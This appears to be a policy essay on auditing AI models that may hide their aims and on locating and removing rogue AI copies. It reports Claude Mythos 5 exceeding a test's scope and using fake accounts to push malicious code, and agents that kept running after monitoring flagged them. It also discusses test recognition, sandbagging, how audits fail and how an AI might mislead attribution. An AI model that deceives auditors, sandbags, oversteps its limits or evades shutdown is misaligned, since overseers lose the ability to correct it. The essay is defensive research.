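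Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills were getting harder to measure. Their findings make METR's forecast more plausible but don't confirm it. In March, agents were already strong at engineering, but poor judgement and poor stealth held them back. A model could become a much better researcher and still be unable to hide its activity from a determined investigator.

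The summer's incidents are also ambiguous. The group of agents at OpenAI was not small, and its message board came back after staff unknowingly erased it. But OpenAI had started those agents itself, and they had never faced a serious effort to remove them.

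## Auditing a model that may be concealing its aims

Auditors already have the model, so they can question it thousands of times, read everything it writes and examine what happens inside it while it works. But a misaligned model may behave well whenever it can tell it's being tested, and its results will then look like those of a model with good aims. This is a smaller version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, because the model has to hide its aims only until the test is over.

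### Why good behaviour in tests can prove little

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations. If auditors give it 300 independent tests, it has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of behaving well in all of them, so the auditors have a 95% chance of catching it. Now suppose the model recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those. The auditors' chance of catching it falls to

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)^300 ≈ 14%

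They can make up for this with more tests, but they soon need a great many:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of catching it in 300 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | about 300 |
| 50% | 78% | about 600 |
| 80% | 45% | about 1,500 |
| 95% | 14% | about 6,000 |
| 99% | 3% | about 30,000 |

A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Auditors who initially think there is a 10% chance that the model is concealing its aims should lower that to about 0.5% after 300 clean tests if such a model can't recognise tests, but only to 8.7% if it would recognise 95% of them.

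The table also assumes that the tests are independent. As with repeated searches, another 5,700 tests may add nothing if the model recognises them all by the same feature.

A misaligned model could also mistake real work for a test. It would then behave well during that work, which would limit the harm it did. Developers could encourage this mistake by making tests and real use look as similar as possible.

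### Whether models recognise tests

AI companies already treat models' ability to recognize evaluations as a problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December study of monitoring, says that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

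Newer models have behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 did in a security test, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the newer models knew they were in a test. In the Mythos 5 test, which AISI reported in August 2026, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

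Repeating the test wouldn't easily settle the matter. A newer model that was just as reckless as Mythos 5, but recognised 95% of test runs and behaved well in those, would have about a 64% chance of completing 43 runs without a single reckless action.

A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested, as in the four other intrusions that Anthropic disclosed. An audit can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use.

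Auditors can partly avoid the problem by studying what a model has already done, since it can't change its past behavior once an audit begins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. An AI agent first looked through roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three intrusions. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, so Anthropic widened it to about 481 million. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no other case of similar severity.

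That is far more evidence than 300 tests could provide, but on a narrower question. The search was for models that had reached real systems, so it would have missed a model that only concealed its aims. Many of the transcripts also came from tests and training, where a model might have recognised that it was being tested or trained.

Companies also publish scores on tests of their models' alignment. Cotra points out that these scores are hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the models to do well on the tests.

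### Planting a secret and looking for it

Auditors of an ordinary model may never learn whether they were right about its aims. Researchers therefore test how well audits work by running audit games, in which one team trains a secret into a model and another team tries to discover it.

In Anthropic's 2025 study, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model an objective and trained the model to conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training is scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams discovered the objective. This is encouraging, but the exercise didn't include any models without a hidden objective, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have wrongly reported one.

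*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game AISI ran to study sandbagging, the term researchers use when a model deliberately does badly on tests of ability. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were innocent. Some of the models also had strange but harmless habits, such as switching between languages while reasoning.

A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them. They judged only one of the five correctly, fewer than the two or three expected from tossing a coin for each. They put the chance that each innocent model was sandbagging at over 90%, although Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence. The team also wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the sandbaggers.

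The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could train the models. They caught Cedar and cleared one of the innocent models, but dropped their correct suspicion of the other sandbagger, and ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. They might have done better with more time, because they had not yet trained that sandbagger on the one kind of task where it underperformed.

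People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They chose 14 behaviours, ranging from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and planted each in four models using different combinations of training methods. They also trained all 56 models not to admit to the behaviours. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

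| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue, written by a second AI | 58.0% |
| A tool that gets the model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Openings for the model's answers, written by a second AI | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated tester called Petri | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

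Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a real auditor wouldn't know which of the ten to believe. The agent found one model's planted bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone. At that rate, auditors would need 47 runs for a 95% chance of getting the right answer at least once, and they would have 470 guesses to check. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a guess is much easier than thinking of the right one, so checking them all might still be feasible.

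How the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success rate more than most of the tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a future misaligned model would resemble, so an audit method that works well on one group could give developers false confidence.

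### What each method contributes

Behavioural tests need the least access, because an outsider can run them through an ordinary chat window. *AI Deception* (2025), a research survey, describes tests such as hostile questioning, long cross-examinations and checks for consistency across tasks. In AuditBench, the agent easily found flattery and self-promotion because they showed up in the models' ordinary answers.

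Behavioural tests can also expose a secret that depends on who is asking. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this in conversation, and tools for examining the model's internal activity didn't help. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it kept writing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the secret in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the easier versions of the model.

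Behavioural tests are much weaker when misbehaviour looks like an honest mistake. In the AISI game, the auditors couldn't tell from Cedar's wrong answers that it could have done better, because a less able model would have made similar errors.

A model's written reasoning can reveal why it did something, which is often unclear from its behaviour alone. If a model writes that it is giving a wrong answer on purpose, auditors don't have to infer its motive. Auditors in the sandbagging game had no such evidence, because the researchers had trained the models directly to underperform and the models had no need to reason about it.

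Written reasoning has also become less complete since METR's study of the four companies. According to Ifeng, AISI reported in December that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the figure was at most about 6 minutes. Recent models are better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though this is still difficult to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The study didn't measure how often models leave subjects out without being told to.

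Training can also make a model's reasoning misleading. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what actually determines its behaviour. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had exposed chains of thought to this kind of pressure "quite a lot".

Auditors with access to the weights can examine a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it works. One method is to train a probe, a simple program that looks for activation patterns associated with deception. In the AISI game, probes correctly flagged one sandbagger and would have led to somewhat better judgements overall. But they also wrongly flagged innocent models with strange habits, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

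Other tools translate activations into descriptions that people or AI agents can read. For the model with the bias against AI regulation, one such tool detected features related to AI governance and criticism of government. This gave the agent a subject to ask about, and it found the bias in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. At that rate, five runs and 50 guesses would give auditors a better than 95% chance of finding it. But this was one of the tool's best results, and the tool provided little benefit across all the models.

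Researchers can also try to make a model more honest by altering its activations. In AuditBench this did more harm than good, because the altered models often confessed falsely to misbehaviour and the agent wasted time investigating it. Auditors who tried to make a model act as though it was in real use would face a similar difficulty, since they would have to show that any bad behaviour came from the model and not from their changes.

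Further training produced the clearest result in the AISI study. When researchers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test, it recovered its full ability every time. Training on other kinds of task didn't reliably work. The single-answer training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly as a way to remove sandbagging, since a developer who wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging.

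This method is harder to apply to aims than to abilities. An auditor can show a model the right answer to a chemistry question, but has no equivalent example that would bring out the model's real aims. Training the model to give good answers about its aims might only teach it what auditors like to hear, as with Karnofsky's television-buying assistant.

### Planted secrets and aims that arise in training

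When researchers plant a secret in a model, they can check an audit's findings against it, which makes failures especially informative. In the AISI game, a competent team with reasonable tools missed a model that was deliberately underperforming and wrongly flagged three that weren't. A company that relies on the same methods can't assume its own auditors would do better.

Successes are harder to interpret, because a secret planted by brief extra training may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that such training changes only a small, readable part of a model's internal workings. An aim that developed gradually over months of training might be spread much more widely. The auditors in these games also knew what sort of secret to look for, whereas real auditors might have to find an aim that nobody has thought of.

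Planted secrets can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, as a malicious developer might do to fool inspectors. A model that decided on its own to do badly might have to reason about it first, and could reveal its intent in that written reasoning. But it might also notice what the auditors were doing and adapt, which the planted sandbaggers couldn't do.

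The models in these games were also fairly weak by the standards of late 2026. AuditBench's main results and both of AISI's final sandbaggers used Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. Stronger models would probably conceal things better, but auditors would also have stronger AI agents. The agent Sheshadri and colleagues used, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even at the time, and it made some basic mistakes. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have used one of the simpler tools, it never did. Better agents might therefore get more out of existing tools, although they wouldn't help where the tools reveal nothing.

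### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August risk report, Anthropic had to judge real models from evidence of this kind. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and has gone unnoticed. It gives four reasons, which it relies on together: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, its review of how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. It says that some of these alone make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

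The four pieces of evidence are weaker in combination if they could all be wrong for the same reason. If each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of five, an illustrative number, and they were independent, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 625. But if models recognise tests, the assessments of earlier and current models could both be mistaken, and the combined factor could be far smaller.

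METR published its review of this part of the report on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

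This conclusion would be wrong if the models were hiding their abilities, and Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that their covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. Even so, it seems reasonable to trust evidence about abilities more than evidence about aims. The AISI game suggests that a little training on the right task can bring out an ability that a model has been hiding, at least when auditors know which task to use and can recognise a correct answer. Those conditions are easier to meet for programming than for something like long-term strategy, where nobody has a set of correct answers to check against.

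The review was also fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part, but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

Limited capability is reassuring only until the models improve. METR reviewed a report on the models Anthropic had by July, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 about three weeks after the review appeared.

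## What can be done before and after a hidden AI is found

Suppose investigators discover that a misaligned AI is running on a rented cloud account, and that the man renting the account is knowingly helping it. They have identified the machine but can't switch it off themselves. They also don't yet know whose model it is, whether it has copies elsewhere, or how they would confirm that every copy was gone.

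### Closing one account

The cloud company could stop the account within minutes, but whether it would depends mostly on what the AI has been doing. If the AI had been breaking into other computers, the company would probably close the account the same day, and the police or an intelligence agency could step in if it didn't. Governments have decades of practice fighting botnets and foreign hackers.

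An AI that earned its money honestly and paid its bills would be more awkward to deal with. Investigators would have to ask the company to drop a good customer because of what the investigators believed about his software's aims. Running an AI model isn't generally a crime, and the man could truthfully say he had chosen to run this one. The owner of the weights could go to court if they had been stolen, but it isn't obvious who could do so if the developer had released them for anyone to download.

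The company might well close the account anyway, because hosting an AI that people suspect of plotting against them would be terrible publicity. Banks and card companies could also refuse to deal with the man. So a single well-behaved copy is probably easier to shut down than it would be through the law alone. But nobody has to act quickly, and he can open an account elsewhere while they decide.

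There is also no agreed point at which a case like this becomes an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

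If decisions to switch off copies of a hidden AI are slow, the AI can keep spreading even when investigators find every copy. Suppose each copy starts a new one every ten days on average, and investigators spot every copy on the day it starts. If they take five days to get a copy switched off, each copy leaves half a successor on average, and the AI dies out. If they take 20 days, each copy leaves two successors on average, and the number of copies keeps growing.

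### Finding the rest

The investigators may want to leave the first copy running for a while. Its server might hold payment records, login details or messages that lead to other copies, and some of that evidence could be lost when the server is turned off. Watching the copy for a week may show them where the others are, but it also gives the AI a week to do harm, make more copies or notice that it is being watched. Police face the same choice with botnets, and usually try to seize all the important servers at once. For an AI with copies in five countries, this means getting companies and courts in all five to act on the same day.

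Knowing which model the AI runs on can save much of this work. If every copy sends its requests to one company's model, as OpenClaw agents can, that company can cut them all off without knowing where they are. The copies would then need another company's model, so the first company would have to warn the others quickly. If the AI runs on its own copy of the weights, knowing the model helps less, but the developer can still tell investigators what hardware to look for.

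Even a very good search can easily miss a copy of a hidden AI. If investigators have a 95% chance of finding each of 20 copies, and the chances are independent, they have only a 36% chance of finding all 20. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, they would need a 99.7% chance of finding each one.

Health officials declare an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, which is twice the longest time the virus normally takes to cause symptoms. No similar waiting period could show that a hidden AI is gone, since a copy on an unplugged disk could start up again after 42 days or after ten years. Investigators could count the copies recorded in the AI's own files, or offer it a deal in exchange for their locations, but both methods rely on information the AI could have falsified.

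### Who to blame

Attribution matters even more when governments don't know whether they are dealing with an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in 2025 with 11 to 14 different players each time, 50 in all. They played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

Each run had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were starting to take over factories, and nobody knew why.

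In the first turn, the players wanted to do very different things depending on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Work closely with China, and fast, to lock down networks |

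The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A wrong first guess about who was behind the attack would therefore do lasting damage, and an AI that understood this would have a reason to leave clues pointing to China. The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

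The players also found that they had no way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, which many thought would need help from AI companies. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down only those. Some pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks they needed to organise a response. Players in all four runs wanted a private channel to China that existed before the crisis. In two runs they discussed what to tell the public, and couldn't agree on whether civilians should go out and destroy dangerous machines.

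About two-thirds of the players were analysts at RAND or elsewhere, and only seven were current or former top officials, so a real meeting might go differently. Attribution may also be harder in practice, because in the exercise the organisers told the players the answer after a week. Outside researchers took about three months to recognise the agents on DseWiki, even though many had signed their posts with OpenAI's name. A deadly attack would attract far more investigators than spam on an old wiki, but a capable AI would presumably leave fewer clues to its origin.

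### When nobody knows where it is

Responders who can't locate an AI have to act against every place where it might be. Suppose that an AI has 100 copies somewhere among a million rented servers:

| What responders know | Servers they must switch off | Harmless servers lost for each copy removed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly which servers have copies | 100 | 0 |
| Which 1,000 servers the copies are among | 1,000 | 9 |
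| Which 10,000 servers the copies are among | 10,000 | 99 |
| Only that the copies are among the million | 1,000,000 | 9,999 |

The AI is equally dangerous in every row. If people are frightened enough of it, they may accept the harm in the last row, including harm to the hospitals and banks that use those servers.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do in the worst case, where an AI has spread around the world and threatens humanity. Vermeer, who also worked on the Robot Insurgency study, picked three measures that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

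The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. One explosion gives a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The walls of a data centre would weaken the pulse, and nobody can know by how much without testing it. The power grid might fail while many of the servers survived. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and fire back. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option, and notes that if people knew which data centres the AI was using, they could cut the power to those.

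Another option is to shut down the internet. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the top level of its address book, which turns website names into numbers, have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the entries, so most lookups would probably work for about another day, and a capable AI could use the numbers directly. Cutting the physical connections would take even longer, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. At best, a shutdown would stop the AI from spreading. People would then have to remove it from every infected machine, and organise that work without the internet.

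Vermeer's third option is to use specialised AI. One version would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power so that the rogue AI couldn't use it. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures, but they don't exist yet. The hunter would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could steal. But a hunter independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might also be hard for humans to control. Even an off switch could be a weakness, because the rogue AI might find and use it.

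These results are gloomy partly because Vermeer set aside most of the gentler options, including local power cuts and anything that needs other countries' agreement. Few hidden AIs would justify the drastic ones. Hardly anyone would agree to switch off a million servers to get rid of a small, quiet AI, and by the time it had done enough harm to change their minds, it might have spread too far. This is a strong reason to prepare while an AI can still be located, or before there is one to locate.

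### Inside the developer's own data centre

In the OpenAI case that Rein cited, an agent kept running long after monitoring software flagged it. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the automatic system for stopping the run had failed.

OpenAI changed its methods that autumn. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company now trains its most advanced models offline, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to test these barriers. Control Room, OpenAI's central system for stopping jobs, is designed to halt models' output if it breaks down, so an agent would gain nothing by disabling it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports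 that Control Room covers all research on frontier models, that OpenAI is extending it to other research, and that models in public use have separate arrangements.

OpenAI also wants written safety arguments before any frontier training run of this kind continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so for now these are guidelines the company applies to itself.

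Of all the preventive measures, these changes probably do the most to stop an AI from hiding on OpenAI's own machines. They have almost no effect on the public's privacy, because everything happens on those machines. They do inconvenience researchers, whose models can't look things up online during training, and a fault in Control Room can stop everyone's work at once. The changes don't reach other companies' data centres, and they don't stop an agent that keeps its files on a stranger's server and runs on a model the public can already use.

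### Rented machines

Sellers of compute could check who their customers are, much as banks do. A commenter on Segerie's post found that at least one seller didn't do this in 2024. A check would make it harder for an AI to rent machines under an invented name, and would give investigators a person to contact.

Whether sellers' checks would catch a hidden AI depends largely on how big an order must be to trigger them. The 36 servers that could run a thousand agents in the earlier calculation contain 288 processors. If sellers checked only customers who rented 100 or more, the AI could avoid the checks by renting 12 servers, or 96 processors, from each of three firms. A limit of 16 processors would catch anyone renting enough for even one copy of the trillion-parameter model. But it would also catch many university groups and small start-ups, and it could miss an AI that used a smaller model,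 which might need only one processor.

These checks miss stolen computing time and privately owned hardware, and they don't stop human helpers. The man in the opening example would pass because he is a real customer using his own name. Governments could cover some private hardware by tracking the most advanced chips after they leave the factory, but it would be very hard to include gaming cards in people's homes without intruding on millions of people. Identity checks also intrude on privacy, because hundreds of hosting firms would hold copies of passports, and thieves would eventually steal them from some of those firms.

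### Models that run on somebody else's servers

The companies that run models for customers are well placed to spot a hidden agent that relies on their services. Bollinger and colleagues point out that these companies aren't the ones now looking for AI loss of control, and recommend formal arrangements for sharing data with independent monitors. Sharing would also help the companies warn one another about an agent that one of them has cut off, which could otherwise sign up with another.

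The loss of privacy could be large. People ask AI models about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' secrets, and a monitor that could read all of it would have access to much of their private lives. The companies could share much less, such as account details and patterns of use for customers they had already cut off. That would be enough to stop a known agent from moving to another company, but it would be less help in finding one that nobody had noticed. Neither approach would reveal an AI that ran its own weights on its own machine.

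OpenAI has asked governments to go further than voluntary sharing. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that developers, the companies that run models, those that build products on them, and users should all have a legal duty to secure the systems they control. The duty would extend beyond the leading laboratories, which matters because a hidden AI could pick the least careful company. It would also be harder for small firms to meet than for OpenAI, which already has a large security team.

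### Agents on the open web

An agent identifier is a digital credential that shows a website which company or person is responsible for an agent. If the agents on DseWiki had carried identifiers, the moderator could have complained to whoever was responsible for them in early June.

Identifiers could make harmless agents easier to set aside, even though a misaligned agent could leave its identifier off or pretend to be a person. In the earlier example of 100 rogue agents among 10 million accounts, fewer than 1% of the detector's alarms were real. Suppose 99% of the harmless agents carried identifiers and none of the rogue ones did. Investigators could then search only the 100,000 or so accounts without one. The same detector would raise about 100 false alarms and 90 true ones, so nearly half its alarms would be real.

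This advantage would disappear if rogue agents could steal or borrow identifiers, because the search would then skip the accounts it was meant to find. If websites turned away every visitor without an identifier, people would have to prove they were human to read the news. An identifier that named the user would also let websites track what that person's agent reads. Naming only the developer would be more private but would make it harder to tell who was responsible.

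### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI developers to report serious incidents to the state. Under the California law, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these incidents include a loss of control that causes injury and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

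Both deadlines start only when a developer knows that something has happened. An OpenAI team saw some of its agents' forbidden activity in late May, but didn't realise what the messages meant, so this probably didn't count as discovering a reportable incident. If it had, California's deadline would have fallen in mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Developers also have a reason not to look too closely, because neither deadline starts for an incident they never find.

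The reports may do little to help anyone find other copies. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, a New York report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It need not include the names, phrases and strings of data that volunteers used to trace agents from DseWiki to other websites. The bill text published by the law firm Sidley also exempts California's reports from the state's public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that state officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The exemption protects trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, but it also keeps them from amateurs like those who did much of the searching in 2026.

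Members of the public can also file reports, which could help with an AI that has left its developer's servers if somebody recognises it as an AI. Apart from these reports, the laws mainly cover activity that the developer can see, and they would be much less useful against an AI that a private person had built from downloaded weights. They cost ordinary users almost nothing and barely reduce their privacy.

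### An independent monitor

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body to bring such scattered evidence together. It would be a federation, so that no single country controlled it, and independent of the leading AI companies. Its staff would work mainly from public sources and rely on government AI safety institutes for access to confidential data. Bollinger's team thinks charitable donors could pay for a first version now, and considers steady funding from outside the industry the most useful single step.

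The body would be best at noticing patterns that no single victim could see, such as the same odd phrases appearing on a dozen small websites. Bollinger and colleagues would start with AI systems that institutions have installed on purpose, because those can go wrong without any new capability. They cite a coding agent that was asked to fix a routine bug at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, but deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. That agent wasn't hiding, and the outage would have been hard to miss. A gradual change in a trusted system's decisions would be harder to see from outside, although purchasing records and budgets might show it.

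An AI running on its own hardware would still be nearly invisible to the monitor, and so would one on its developer's servers unless the developer shared its records. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that public sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. A permanent organisation that collects people's posts and conversations would also need strict limits on what it kept.

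The proposed monitoring organisation would give warnings but could not switch an AI off. If it had found the AI in the opening example, it would have had to telephone the cloud company like anyone else. The company might have responded faster than it would to a stranger, especially if the two had agreed beforehand on what evidence the company needed and who could make the decision overnight.
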